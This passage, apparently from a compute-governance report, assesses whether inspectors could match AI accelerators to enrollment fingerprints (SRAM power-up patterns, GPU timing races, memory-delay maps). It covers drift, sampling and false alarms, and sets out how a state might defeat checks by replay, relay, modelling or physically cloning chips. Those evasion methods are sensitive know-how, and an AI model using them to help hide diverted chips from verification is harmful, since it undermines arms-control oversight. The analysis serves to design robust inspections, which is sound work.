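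It would also help to let the chips rest between burn-in and enrollment. Santana-Andreo and colleagues applied 2.5 volts to 832 SRAM cells designed for 1.2 volts for 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. The average error rose from 0.78% to 7.93%. After a day and a half without power it had fallen to 5.50%, and it then stayed near 5.3% until the last measurement on day 14. An enrollment record made immediately after burn-in would include the part of the shift that disappears within days.

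An accelerator's fingerprint drifts fastest during its first year of use. A fingerprint first recorded after that year should therefore stay accurate for longer than one recorded when the accelerator was new, but the accelerator's earlier history remains unverified.

### Why the stored data affects the drift

Suppose a cell's first pull-up transistor has a threshold 20 millivolts lower than the second's, so the cell starts as 1. While the cell stores that 1, the first transistor is on and ages, and the second is off. If the first transistor's threshold rises by 5 millivolts, the gap shrinks to 15 millivolts, and noise is more likely to make the cell start as 0 at the next power-up. If the cell had stored a 0, the second transistor's threshold would have risen instead, widening the gap to 25 millivolts.

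Storing a chip's own power-up pattern in its SRAM gradually weakens the fingerprint, and storing the inverse strengthens it. In *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, Maes and van der Leest (2014) tested several realistic ways of using the memory in an accelerated ageing experiment on 65-nanometre SRAM. Many reduced reliability less than natural ageing did, and some made the pattern more reliable over time. These methods need no change to the circuit and no preparation before the chip goes into use.

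A working accelerator constantly overwrites its registers and caches, which should age both halves of each cell more evenly than holding one pattern would. In memory that the driver fills with zeros and then leaves idle, cells that tend to power up as 0 do so less reliably over time, while cells that tend to power up as 1 do so more reliably, and the share of ones in the power-up pattern slowly rises. The amount of each kind of ageing would depend on the accelerator's workload, and none of the tests below used an accelerator.

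### What ageing tests on SRAM found

The longest test ran in real time from February 2017 to February 2019. Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 Arduino boards on and off every 5.4 seconds and read their memory each time, about 11 million times per board (*Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, 2020). The average error against the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, and the worst board reached 3.25%. The average distance between boards stayed at 46.8%. The error grew faster at the start than in the second year, which is consistent with the power law.

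| Test | Memory | Treatment | Error at start | Error at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 microcontrollers at 5 volts | Two years at room temperature | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Earlier test by Maes and colleagues, as Wang and colleagues report it | 65 nm | Accelerated, equal to two years | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 832 cells, 65 nm | 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts, then 14 days off | 0.78% | 5.33% |
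| Masoumian and colleagues | Four memories on two boards, 14 nm | 18 weeks at 75 °C | 4% to 6% | Under 13% |

Wang and colleagues argue from their result that accelerated tests overestimate ageing. They may be partly right, but the accelerated tests used different memories from theirs, and their Arduino chips were off for 30% of every cycle, which gave them time to recover. Their 5-volt microcontroller is also a poor substitute for an accelerator.

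The 14-nanometre chips aged much faster than the Arduino boards. Masoumian and colleagues measured the pattern at 25 °C and, between measurements, heated the chips to 75 °C while each cell held its power-up value. They estimate that the 18 weeks equalled about half a year of ordinary use, and that the error grew by 1 to 1.2 percentage points per month. On the Arduino boards, it grew by only about 0.02 percentage points per month. Masoumian and colleagues give the Arduino increase as 0.74% per month, but that is a percentage of the error itself.

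If the error kept rising at the same monthly rate, as Masoumian and colleagues assume, it would rise by at least 36 percentage points in three years, making the chip unrecognisable. Their ageing model predicts a much smaller rise. If the error grows in proportion to the shift in threshold voltage and the exponent is 1/4, a rise of 7 points in half a year becomes about 11 points in three years. The total error would then be about 16%, still below a threshold of 25%. The two forecasts differ enough to justify a longer test.

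The result is more worrying for accelerators. The half-year estimate assumes ordinary use at 25 °C, but a busy GPU runs much hotter, often at 60 °C or more, so 18 weeks at 75 °C may be close to 18 weeks of its normal work. However, the cells in this test held the most damaging data possible. When Masoumian and colleagues stored the inverse pattern, the error fell below its starting level.

Average errors also hide what happens to individual cells. Of the 788 cells that Santana-Andreo and colleagues found perfectly stable at first, 91 became unstable under stress, and 732 were stable after two weeks of rest. Some of the others now always started as 0, where before they had always started as 1. Averaging more readings would not correct those cells, because the error is the same every time. *Silicon Dating* and *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) treat such changes as evidence that a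 chip sold as new has already been used.

### Stability runs on GPUs

Tests on GPUs last hours or weeks. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 fully busy for six hours and mapped the delays between its SMs and its memory about once a minute. The median temperature was 62 °C and the median power was 384 watts. Over 358 maps, the delay measured for a typical SM varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Every map correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. On the RTX PRO 6000, filling 60, 80 or 90 gibibytes of memory made almost no difference.

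The map stayed very steady over the six-hour run, but the run tested little that an inspector would worry about. The card stayed at full load throughout, nobody restarted it, and measuring in clock cycles hides any change that slows the whole chip equally. The high correlation would also help identify a card only if other RTX 5090s matched its first map less well, and Alpay and Alpay measured just one. Two cards of the same model have the same layout, so their maps might also correlate above 0.99. Alpay and Alpay did no comparable run on the V100, H200 or B200, which were short-term rentals.

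Laor and colleagues ran DrawnApart for much longer, testing 21 machines over 24 days. That is long enough to reveal day-to-day changes in temperature and background software, but hardly any ageing. On a machine already two years old, another 24 days would increase the threshold shift by only about 0.5% if the exponent is 1/6. To see ageing, researchers would have to start with new GPUs, heat GPUs artificially or repeat the test years later.

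Restarts are the more immediate problem. In the reboot test described earlier, the classifier misidentified about half of the new fingerprints. Still, enough of the fingerprint evidently survives ordinary use to be useful. Laor and colleagues added DrawnApart to a browser-tracking program and extended its median tracking time by up to 67%, though the program also used the browser's settings and did not rely on the GPU alone.

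Tee and Happel did not test the effects of power cycling, transport or temperature changes on their H200s. All three would occur if a manufacturer enrolled an accelerator at the factory and an inspector measured it in a data centre. DrawnApart's reboot test gives some reason to expect lower accuracy after a restart.

The next table lists the evidence for each type of fingerprint. The errors are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things.

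| Fingerprint | Main cause of drift | Longest test found | Hardware | Remaining error | Data for data-centre accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path delays | Voltage, ageing | 16 hours of artificial ageing, equal to about 92 days | Spartan-6 FPGAs | Not measured for identification | None |
| Timing of execution units | Restarts, software updates | 24 days | 21 machines | About half misidentified after a restart, in a separate test on ten computers | None |
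| Seeded race between SMs | Unknown | No stability test | 24 H200s | 1.2% under similar conditions | Accuracy only |
| Map of memory delays | Unknown | Six hours | One RTX 5090 | 0.09 cycles of variation | Short runs only |
| SRAM power-up | Temperature, ageing | Two years | 16 Arduino boards | 3% of bits, but up to 13% on 14 nm chips after 18 weeks of heat | None |
| Power and clock speed | Temperature, cooling, repairs | Several months | A100s and H100s | Under 1% variation in speed | Yes |
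| Electromagnetic emissions | Refitting, temperature, ageing | Five sessions | Ten microcontrollers | Equal error rate of 16% | None |

Power and clock speed have the best stability data on accelerators, but one or two such measurements cannot single out a chip among thousands. SRAM fingerprints have the best evidence overall, but it comes from memory that an inspector can read. On an accelerator, the inspector would first have to find a way to read the SRAM.

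### Reducing drift

Several remedies reduce the drift itself, but they place some burden on the owner or the inspector. Fixing the clock speeds, waiting for the temperature to settle and running the same software as at enrollment take only time. Raising the acceptance threshold takes no extra work to set up, but it lets more substitutes through unless the fingerprints of different chips differ as much as SRAM patterns do.

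Choosing stable cells works well if the inspector can identify them. Santana-Andreo and colleagues identified them by lowering the supply voltage in small steps until each cell lost its stored value. A cell with a strong preference for 1 keeps a stored 1 down to very low voltages but loses a stored 0 at a higher voltage, and the gap between these two voltages measures the strength of the preference. The 223 cells with the largest gaps made no errors during the experiment. On an accelerator, this method would require control of the memory's supply voltage in steps of a few millivolts, which probably only the manufacturer could provide. Counting errors over many power-ups is simpler, but it can miss cells that are stable now and will fail after ageing.

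Storing the inverse of an SRAM fingerprint in the same memory would preserve the fingerprint for years, but the accelerator needs its registers and caches for computation. The manufacturer could reserve a small block of memory for the fingerprint, but the fingerprint would then depend partly on a feature designed into the chip. The owner's machine would also have to hold the inverse pattern, and anyone who can read that pattern can work out the fingerprint.

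### Re-enrollment

An inspector can also update a chip's record with the new measurement after each successful match, so the next comparison has to allow only for drift since the last visit. Because drift slows with age, the first few visits should be close together and later ones can be further apart.

The new record can be trusted only if it comes from the same chip that matched the old one. The inspector therefore has to take the new measurement in the same session as the match and watch the chip in between. If the owner could supply the new record later, or had an hour alone with the server, a substitute's fingerprint could replace the original, and the substitute would then pass every later inspection. An accidental false match would have the same lasting effect, whereas with a fixed record the substitute would have to match the original fingerprint again at each visit.

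A weak fingerprint also allows the owner to swap chips in small steps. Suppose a chip's recorded leakage is 80 watts, and the inspector accepts a difference of 2 watts and updates the record at each visit. The owner could present a chip that leaks 82 watts, then one that leaks 84, and by the fifth visit the recorded leakage would be 90 watts. To prevent this, the inspector should keep the original record and limit the total change as well as the change since the last visit. The inspector should also look more closely at a chip whose leakage keeps rising at the same temperature and voltage, because ageing raises the threshold voltage and so reduces leakage. Small steps are impossible with an SRAM fingerprint, because any other chip differs in nearly half its bits.

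Some changes are too abrupt for re-enrollment to follow. If a new driver rearranges a timing fingerprint, the inspector can match the chip under the old driver, install the new one and re-enroll the chip in the same session. This works only while the old driver still runs on the machine. If the owner has replaced the server's board since the last visit and the chip no longer matches, nothing in the fingerprint connects the two records. The inspector would have to rely on other evidence, such as an unbroken seal or a valid attestation report, and the new record would be no more trustworthy than that evidence.

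## Could someone imitate an enrolled fingerprint?

An owner who controls the server could probably imitate any fingerprint that never changes, because the server can resend an earlier reading. A fingerprint that depends on a new challenge for each reading is harder to imitate, but nobody has shown that one from a GPU would withstand a determined attempt. Altering one accelerator to behave like another would probably be harder still.

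Suppose a state has moved a declared accelerator to a secret site and put another of the same model in its place. The table lists four ways the state could still give an inspector the original's fingerprint.

| Threat | Where the right answer comes from | Fingerprints most at risk | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A reading that the state recorded earlier | SRAM patterns, maps of memory delays, and timing or power tests that never change | A new question each time |
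| Relay | The genuine chip, which answers from the secret site | Any fingerprint that reaches the inspector through the owner's server | A short deadline, or cutting the server's connections |
| Modelling | A calculation of how the genuine chip would behave | Timing tests, even with new questions, and power readings | Answers that take longer to calculate than to measure |
| Physical alteration | The substitute, after the state has changed it | Power readings, and possibly small blocks of SRAM | Many separate parts of the chip to match |

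### Who controls the reading?

A program's results pass through several layers of software before an inspector sees them. The GPU's firmware reports its power and temperature, the driver starts the program and copies its results into the server's memory, and the operating system sends them on. The owner runs the server and may be able to change the driver. The central weakness of all software readings is that a modified driver could discard the program's results and return numbers from a file, however distinctive the chip is.

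In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay assume that the host, the company renting out a GPU, might swap it or replay another machine's data. Their method puts a summary of the GPU's memory delays into a certificate along with hashes, short codes that reveal any later change to the data. But the hashes cannot show that the data came from the right GPU, because the host could supply an old map of delays before the program creates the certificate. They say that their guarantee is "not tamper-proof" and describe the certificate as a check for "cooperative hosts".

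*SAGE* (2022) describes a way to check that a program has run unaltered on an untrusted GPU. The inspector's software repeatedly sends a challenge to a test program on the GPU, and the test program uses the challenge to calculate a checksum of its own code. If someone has changed the test program, the checksum is either wrong or noticeably late. Once the GPU has passed, it shares a secret key with the inspector's software and accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

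A timed checksum could stop a driver from tampering with a fingerprint program, but it would not identify the chip, because another H200 should calculate the same checksum in the same time. The inspector would have to run the fingerprint program under the same key. A faster GPU model might also hide the delay that would reveal a changed program.

Using the inspector's own instrument, such as a near-field probe or a power meter, removes part of the problem because it bypasses the driver. The accelerator's owner could still interfere with the signal. For example, adding a component that drew an extra 5 watts would make the accelerator seem to leak more than it does. Imitating another chip's emissions at hundreds of positions would be much harder, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to show how hard.

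For a timing test, the inspector could move the accelerator to their own server and use their own driver. They would then have to trust only the accelerator's firmware and board. But the move would require a restart and change the cooling, either of which might change the fingerprint. Tee and Happel prefer software that needs no extra instruments because inspectors could deploy it immediately, but that approach leaves the owner in control of the server.

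### Asking a new question each time

In *PUFs at a Glance*, Rührmair and Holcomb (2014) distinguish PUFs by how many challenges they accept. An SRAM PUF has only one challenge, which is powering on the chip, and its response is the pattern the cells then contain. They explain that such a PUF is secure only if attackers cannot read its response even when they have the chip. If an inspector could read an accelerator's SRAM with ordinary software, its owner could too.

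Asking for a random selection of cells would not prevent a replay, because the owner could store the whole pattern. At 100 megabytes per chip, the patterns of 20,000 H200s would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk drive.

The chip could instead combine its pattern with a random number from the inspector and return only a hash of the two. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) warns that without a fresh number in the hash, an attacker who controls the challenges could map out the full response. The hashing would have to run in circuits or firmware that the owner cannot alter. The chip would also have to correct every error in its pattern before hashing, because one wrong bit changes the entire hash.

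A fingerprint with many possible challenges can prevent replays without hiding anything. Rührmair and Holcomb describe how a bank could put such a PUF in its payment cards. Before issuing a card, the bank records the card's answers to many random challenges. Each time the customer uses the card, the bank sends it a few of those challenges, and it never uses the same one twice.

Tee and Happel use seeds for the same purpose, and require them to be unpredictable and too numerous for the owner to try in advance. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, for instance, and running them all on one H200 would take nearly 400 years.

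The inspector, however, can use only seeds whose answers were recorded at enrollment. One check a day for five years would require about 1,800 seeds. At eight 2.9-second runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, enrollment would take nearly 12 hours per accelerator. Inspectors who visited twice a year would need far fewer seeds.

The list of seeds would also have to stay secret. An owner who obtained it could run all 1,800 seeds once in about an hour and a half, store the answers and then move the chip. Each accelerator should have its own list, because otherwise the owner could take a seed sent to one accelerator, run it on all the others and store their answers.

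Having many challenges does not guarantee that the responses are hard to predict. In the 2026 version of their study, Laor and colleagues calculate that DrawnApart could use 111,110 different sequences of up to five operations, chosen from a set of ten. Recording a response to each would take more than 30 hours at one per second. But they have not tested how well the different sequences work. If the time for a sequence is roughly the sum of the times for its operations, an attacker who had measured the ten operations could estimate the times for all the other sequences.

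### Setting a deadline

A new seed does not prevent a relay, because the genuine chip still produces the answer. During a visit, the inspector can disconnect the server from the network and look for hidden links. A remote inspector can only check whether the answer arrives on time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each extra millisecond in the round trip allows the chip to be up to 100 kilometres further away.

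Tee and Happel therefore require the program's running time to be consistent. The owner must also have no faster way to get the answer, such as optimising the program or overclocking the GPU. If the owner could make the 2.9-second program run 1% faster, they would gain 29 milliseconds and could move the chip up to 2,900 kilometres. To detect a move of 100 kilometres, the inspector would need to know the running time to within a millisecond, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varies between runs.

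A deadline works only if it applies to the fingerprint itself. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents relays because a computer that answers from the wrong place cannot reproduce the enrolled GPU's map of delays. In their test on a B200, however, the location probes timed replies from the host's network connection, and the GPU measured its map separately. A host could answer the probes itself and get the map from a GPU in another country. Putting both results in one certificate does not show that they came from the same machine.

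### Calculating the answer

A deadline can also defeat a model of the chip, but only if the model is slower than the chip. *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) describes "public" PUFs, which rely entirely on this difference in speed. Anyone can obtain a mathematical model that predicts the device's responses, but running the model takes much longer than querying the device.

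Majzoobi and Koushanfar (2011), in *Time-bounded Authentication of FPGAs*, developed a system of this kind and built it on 12 Xilinx Virtex 5 FPGAs. It works as follows:

1. At enrollment, measure the delays of the FPGA's logic blocks and publish them.
2. For each check, send the FPGA a new circuit that uses a random selection of those blocks, followed by random challenges.
3. Calculate the expected answers from the published delays.
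4. Accept the FPGA only if its answers match and arrive before the deadline.

Even the smallest Virtex 5 has 2,400 blocks, and there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose 512 of them. An impostor would have to work out the new circuit from its configuration file and simulate it before the deadline. Majzoobi and Koushanfar argue that this would take too long, because the file format is proprietary and accurate simulation is much slower than real hardware. They add that the difference in speed must be larger than the variation in network delay.

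The deadline has to allow time for the FPGA to load the circuit and then measure the delays. Measuring takes about 98 microseconds. Majzoobi and Koushanfar estimate the loading time at 350 milliseconds, although the file size and data rate they give work out to about 35 milliseconds. Either way, loading takes up nearly all the time allowed, and an impostor could use that time to analyse the file.

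A GPU's owner would have an easier task in some ways, because the GPU's circuits never change and the owner can study the inspector's program and run it on the genuine chip as often as they like. A shortage of answers would not stop the owner, although Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2014) point out in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that an attacker may be unable to collect enough to model a PUF in practice. According to Rührmair and Holcomb, successful models have usually needed between several hundred and a few million answers, and an H200 could run Tee and Happel's program a million times in about 34 days.

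The arbiter PUF, a circuit deliberately designed into a chip, shows why a huge number of challenges may not prevent imitation. Two signals race through a series of stages, and each bit of the challenge determines which paths they take through one stage. With 64 stages there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges, but each stage has only four possible paths, so the answers depend mainly on 256 delays. Machine-learning programs can estimate the effects of those delays from a sample of answers and then predict the rest. Rührmair and Holcomb report that such attacks had succeeded against arbiter PUFs and several more complicated versions.

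The race between SMs might have the same weakness. In the earlier example with three SMs, anyone who knew how long each request took to reach the counter could calculate the order for any set of starting delays. A real GPU has 132 SMs whose requests interfere with one another, so a simple model might fail. But an inspector has to tolerate some noise in a genuine chip's answers, so a forged answer could contain errors of the same size and still pass. A model might even be faster than the GPU, because it could skip the program's deliberate waits.

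Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on each of eight GPUs and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. This prevents an owner from simply replaying a fingerprint recorded for another seed, but it does not show that the fingerprints are unpredictable. The seed determines which threads race and how long they wait, so much of the difference between seeds may be the same on every H200. If so, an owner could run the seed on another H200 and predict only how the enrolled chip's fingerprint differs. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and require the fingerprint to be secure even against someone who has other GPUs' fingerprints for the same seed.

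The researchers say the security of their fingerprint program is not yet established. They expect that establishing it will take several rounds of attempted attacks and improvements, and say that knowledge of the GPU's proprietary design would help greatly. They also suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, including some the owner has never seen. This would make it harder to prepare a model in advance, but someone would have to run the secret programs at enrollment to record answers for later comparison.

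### Testing DrawnApart against spoofing

Laor and colleagues tested whether DrawnApart could catch people who lie about their graphics hardware. Some websites skip the second step of a login when the visitor's browser looks familiar. Someone with a stolen password can therefore try to avoid that step by copying the victim's browser settings, including the renderer string, a line of text that describes the graphics hardware and software. The website can run DrawnApart in the visitor's browser and check whether the timings fit that description.

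A neural network turns the timings into a list of numbers, which the website compares with the average for known devices that have the same renderer string. If the two are similar enough, the website skips the second step. When the threshold was set to catch 99% of spoofing attempts, the website accepted 19.4% of honest visits without the second step. When it was set to catch 99.9%, the website accepted 9.0%. These rates might suit a website, which can ask the remaining visitors for a code. An inspector who got the same results at the 99% threshold would need another way to check about 16,000 of 20,000 genuine accelerators.

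Laor and colleagues simulated each spoofing attempt by comparing a device's timings with the average for a different renderer string. This measured whether a device matched the graphics description in its claimed renderer string, not whether it was a particular chip. Two H200s with the same software would have the same renderer string, so replacing one with the other would not count as spoofing in this test.

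Laor and colleagues argue that their evaluation also covers attackers with identical hardware, because most devices shared a renderer string with at least one other. But an attacker whose GPU actually had the victim's renderer string would match the average about as well as the victim. The test also used the same operation, hyperbolic sine, every time. Laor and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could record and replay the timings, and they leave testing a changing challenge to future work.

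### Altering another chip

Helfmeier and colleagues physically altered a chip in the laboratory so that its SRAM fingerprint matched another chip's (*Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, 2013).

That result came from a proof-of-concept circuit, so it does not show that anyone could do the same to a large accelerator. *Cloning the Unclonable* (Cook, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method is invasive and needs expensive equipment and detailed knowledge of the transistor layout. An accelerator has much smaller transistors and far more of them, and the altered chip would still have to work.

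The difficulty would also depend on what the inspector measures. Rührmair and Holcomb point out that a clone has to match only the responses that someone tests. If an inspector always read the same 1,024 cells and accepted differences of up to 25%, a forger would typically have to change about 256 cells. If the inspector could choose any cells on an H200 at the last moment, the forger would have to change about 200 million. Choosing cells this way requires an enrollment record of the whole pattern and a reading that the owner cannot falsify.

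The lack of a published clone also does not show that copying an accelerator is impossible. A state might have better equipment than a university laboratory and might obtain the chip's layout. Cook and colleagues later copied the response of a designed-in 128-bit delay PUF from one small FPGA to another, although the alteration left detectable traces. Helfmeier and colleagues report that SRAM's power-up pattern can survive the removal of most of a chip's silicon, so an SRAM fingerprint may give less warning of tampering. An inspector would therefore have to check for physical damage even if a chip's fingerprint matched.

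## Could an inspector match a chip to its enrollment record?

An inspector could try to match a chip to its record today with a timing program that runs in seconds and needs no instruments. But nobody has tried the whole procedure on data-centre accelerators, and the trials so far are too small to show how often it would fail across thousands of chips. False alarms are likely to be a bigger practical problem than missed substitutes. Similarly, when engineers tested tags for nuclear missiles in the early 1990s, one tag almost never passed for another, but the readers sometimes rejected the right one.

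### Enrolling the chips and protecting the record

Suppose a state has declared 20,000 H200s at one site, and both sides have agreed to use a program like Tee and Happel's race between SMs. Inspectors would first have to enroll every chip. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would find existing AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities, and inspectors could conveniently enroll the chips as they arrive.

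The inspectors run the program several times on each chip, ideally on different days and with at least one restart in between, so that the record shows how much the chip's own readings vary. They store the fingerprints with the serial number, the driver and firmware versions, the clock settings, the coolant temperature, and the server and slot that held the chip.

Anyone who can alter this record can make a substitute chip pass inspection, and anyone who can read it may be able to forge answers. The inspectors should keep the fingerprints and unused seeds secret but, on the day of enrollment, give the owner a hash of each chip's record. If they later disagree about a chip, the inspectors can reveal its record and the owner can check it against the hash. This also protects the owner from an inspector who invents a mismatch.

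### Choosing and measuring chips on site

In Baker's procedure, inspectors name a random sample of the identifiers a site has declared, and the operator gives them access to those chips. Short notice leaves less time to bring diverted chips back. States that have accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which strengthens the agency's inspection rights, agree to some inspections at two hours' notice instead of the earlier 24. Baker also suggests requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum period, because otherwise an operator could always claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector asks for.

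An inspector who samples chips from the declared list can discover that a listed chip is missing or has been replaced, but not that the site holds chips that were never listed. To find those, the inspector has to pick servers from the floor plan and look for a record that matches each chip inside.

Nobody should move hardware in or out during the inspection. Otherwise, the owner could bring a diverted chip back just for the test, and its fingerprint would match because it is the enrolled chip. Inspectors can watch the exits and seal each server as soon as they select it for testing.

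They then bring the chip to a known state and measure it:

1. The owner stops all work on the server, clears its memory and restarts it.
2. The inspector checks that the driver is the version in the record, fixes the clock speeds, and runs a warm-up program until the chip reaches its enrollment temperature.
3. The inspector sends a seed that nobody has used on this chip since enrollment, and runs the program.
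4. The inspector calculates the distance between the new fingerprint and the chip's record, and compares it with a threshold that both sides agreed on before the visit.
5. If the distance is too large, the inspector repeats the measurement with another seed before anyone touches the server.

Inspectors would also benefit from bringing a reference chip, an accelerator of the same model that they enrolled themselves and have kept in their custody. If this chip doesn't match its own enrollment record when tested at the site, something is wrong with the procedure. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar precaution. According to Baker, the START I treaty allowed the host to supply some of the inspectors' equipment and examine the rest, and the inspectors could use calibration standards to check the equipment for sabotage.

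### How many chips should the inspector check?

If 1% of the chips at a site are substitutes and the test catches every one it meets, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is 0.99ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so 299 checks find at least one substitute with 95% probability. The size of the site hardly matters. An inspector who never draws the same chip twice needs 296 checks for a site with 20,000 chips and 258 for a site with 1,000. The share of substitutes matters much more, because finding one at the same probability takes 59 checks if 5% of the chips are substitutes and 2,995 if only 0.1% are.

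The test does not have to catch every substitute. The inspector needs 299 checks if it catches all of them, 332 if it catches 90%, and 598 if it catches only half. This assumes that the owner picked the substitutes without regard to their fingerprints.

Baker uses nearly the same formula for the whole world. He assumes a stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, which he means to be very high, and a violation that requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. For comparison, he reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks about 25,000 seals a year.

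### False alarms and second measurements

Tee and Happel's program picked the wrong GPU in 1.2% of single runs. This figure is a reasonable substitute for the false non-match rate in calculations until someone measures that rate. Their test did not measure it because it had no acceptance threshold.

At a false non-match rate of 1.2%, an inspector making 299 checks at an honest site would expect three or four false alarms and have a 97% chance of at least one. At a site where 1% of the chips were substitutes, the same checks would also catch about three substitutes, so fewer than half of the mismatches would be actual substitutes. Testing 100,000 genuine chips would produce about 1,200 false alarms. Baker's global scheme would produce between 700 and 7,000 a year.

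The obvious remedy is to measure each doubtful chip again and count it as a mismatch only if it fails twice. If *p* is the chance that a genuine chip fails one measurement and ρ is the correlation between its two results, the chance that it fails both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Genuine chips that fail twice | False alarms in 299 checks | False alarms in 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
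| 0 | 0.014% | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.4 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.37% | 1.1 | 370 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 1,200 |

If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the second measurement removes nearly all the false alarms. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors leaves about nine times as many false alarms as there would be with no correlation.

Repeating a measurement removes most of the effect of random noise, but it doesn't correct for lasting changes. If the first measurement fails because the chip has aged, or because its server has a new board or a different driver, the second will probably fail for the same reason. In Tee and Happel's test, the better of two runs was always right, which suggests that most errors were independent between runs. But at an inspection a year after enrollment, lasting changes may cause a much larger share of the errors.

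The inspector should therefore change something between measurements, for example by restarting the server again, letting the chip cool, or switching to the inspector's own driver. If one measurement wrongly accepts 1% of substitutes, two can accept up to 2%, but this small increase is worthwhile because it removes most of the false alarms.

### What should follow a mismatch?

Some genuine chips will fail twice, so a single mismatch should not count as proof of cheating. An inspector could instead raise the alarm only after several mismatches. Suppose 0.37% of genuine chips fail both measurements, as in the table's third row. If the inspector checks 299 chips at an honest site, the chance that four or more fail is 2.6%. But an inspector who waited for four failures would catch an owner with 1% substitutes about 58% of the time, instead of 95%. With 1,000 checks and an alarm at eight failures,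 the inspector would catch that owner about 96% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 3.5% of the time. Even rare false alarms can therefore more than triple the number of checks needed.

Inspectors can avoid much of this extra work by investigating each mismatch. They would seal the server, so that nobody could exchange the chip, and then look for an explanation:

- **The maintenance log.** The owner may have replaced a faulty accelerator and reported it, or replaced the board around the same chip.
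- **Other evidence of identity.** The inspector can compare the serial number, ask for an attestation report and look for signs that someone has opened the package.
- **The other records.** The inspector can compare the fingerprint with every enrolled chip. If it matches the record for the next server, a technician may have mixed up two accelerators. If it matches a record from another site, the state has to explain how the chip got there. If it matches nothing, the chip may be undeclared, or it may have changed since enrollment.

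Searching all the records for a match requires a much lower false match rate than checking a chip against one record. With 20,000 records and a false match rate of 1%, any chip would match about 200 of them by chance.

Both sides should agree in advance on what happens after an unexplained mismatch. The first response might be more checks at that site, followed by removal of the chip for laboratory examination, and a formal complaint only if mismatches continued. If inspectors had to improvise these steps, an honest owner could reasonably suspect them of acting on political instructions.

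### Why small trials cannot show that the test is reliable

The 480 runs by Tee and Happel allow 55,200 comparisons between different GPUs, but these are repeated measurements of the same 276 pairs.

If a trial finds no false matches in *n* independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 276 pairs, this is 1.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million comparisons, which is the number of pairs in a group of 2,450 chips.

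Even this figure is optimistic, because pairs that share a chip are not independent. A GPU with a very typical fingerprint might come close to matching many others, and a trial could easily include no such GPUs. If each GPU were used in only one pair, 24 GPUs would form 12 pairs, and finding no false matches among them would still allow a false-match rate as high as 22%. The right upper limit for Tee and Happel's trial is between 1.1% and 22%.

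A false match rate of 1% would be acceptable if cheaters chose substitutes at random, as the sampling figures above show. But it would be far too high if an owner with 20,000 spare chips could measure them all and compare them with an enrolled chip before moving it, because about 200 of the spares would pass as that chip. If the false match rate were one in a million, the owner would have only a 2% chance of finding a spare that passed.

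The 98.8% accuracy doesn't show that an inspector could verify a chip's identity either, because it comes from closed-set identification, in which the right answer is always among the records. Suppose a new measurement of chip A is 9 units from its own record and 12 from the nearest other one, while a measurement of chip B is 3 from its own record and 7 from chip C's. Choosing the nearest record identifies both chips correctly. But any threshold that accepts A at a distance of 9 also lets B pass as C at a distance of 7. A program can therefore score 100% at identification and still have no threshold that accepts every true match and rejects every false one.

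Closed-set accuracy also depends on the number of records. If the 1.2% of wrong answers arose because some GPUs have similar fingerprints, errors would become more common as records were added. At a site with 20,000 records, about ten wrong records would typically be closer to a new measurement than the right one. Accuracy might fall much less if the errors came mainly from occasional runs in which a GPU's fingerprint was far from its usual one, which Tee and Happel did observe. They expect that distinguishing more GPUs would take more fingerprints per GPU, both at enrollment and at inspection.

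A larger trial would not need much computing. Ten runs on each of 2,450 H200s would take about 20 hours of GPU time in total. It would be harder to get access to that many GPUs, keep track of which was which, and retest the same ones months later. The group should include chips from the same production lot, since these are the most likely to be alike, and the researchers should move some of them between servers. To show that the false non-match rate was below 0.1%, they would also need about 3,000 error-free comparisons of chips with their own records. Repeated runs on a few chips in one session would not be enough.

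### Identifiers in nuclear arms control

Arms-control inspectors have long needed to know whether an object is the same one they saw before. According to Baker, a few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia used serial numbers to help detect diverted missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them for assemblies of nuclear fuel rods. In the late 1980s the United States also began developing harder-to-copy identifiers for use under START.

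*Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994) describes how the defence contractor BDM tested several of these. The most developed was the reflective particle tag, a patch of clear plastic full of tiny, shiny hematite crystals. Inspectors would apply it to the surface of a missile. A reading device lit the tag from 20 angles and took a picture each time. It then compared each picture with one from the day the tag was made, gave the pair a score from 0 to 100, and took the median of the 20 scores.

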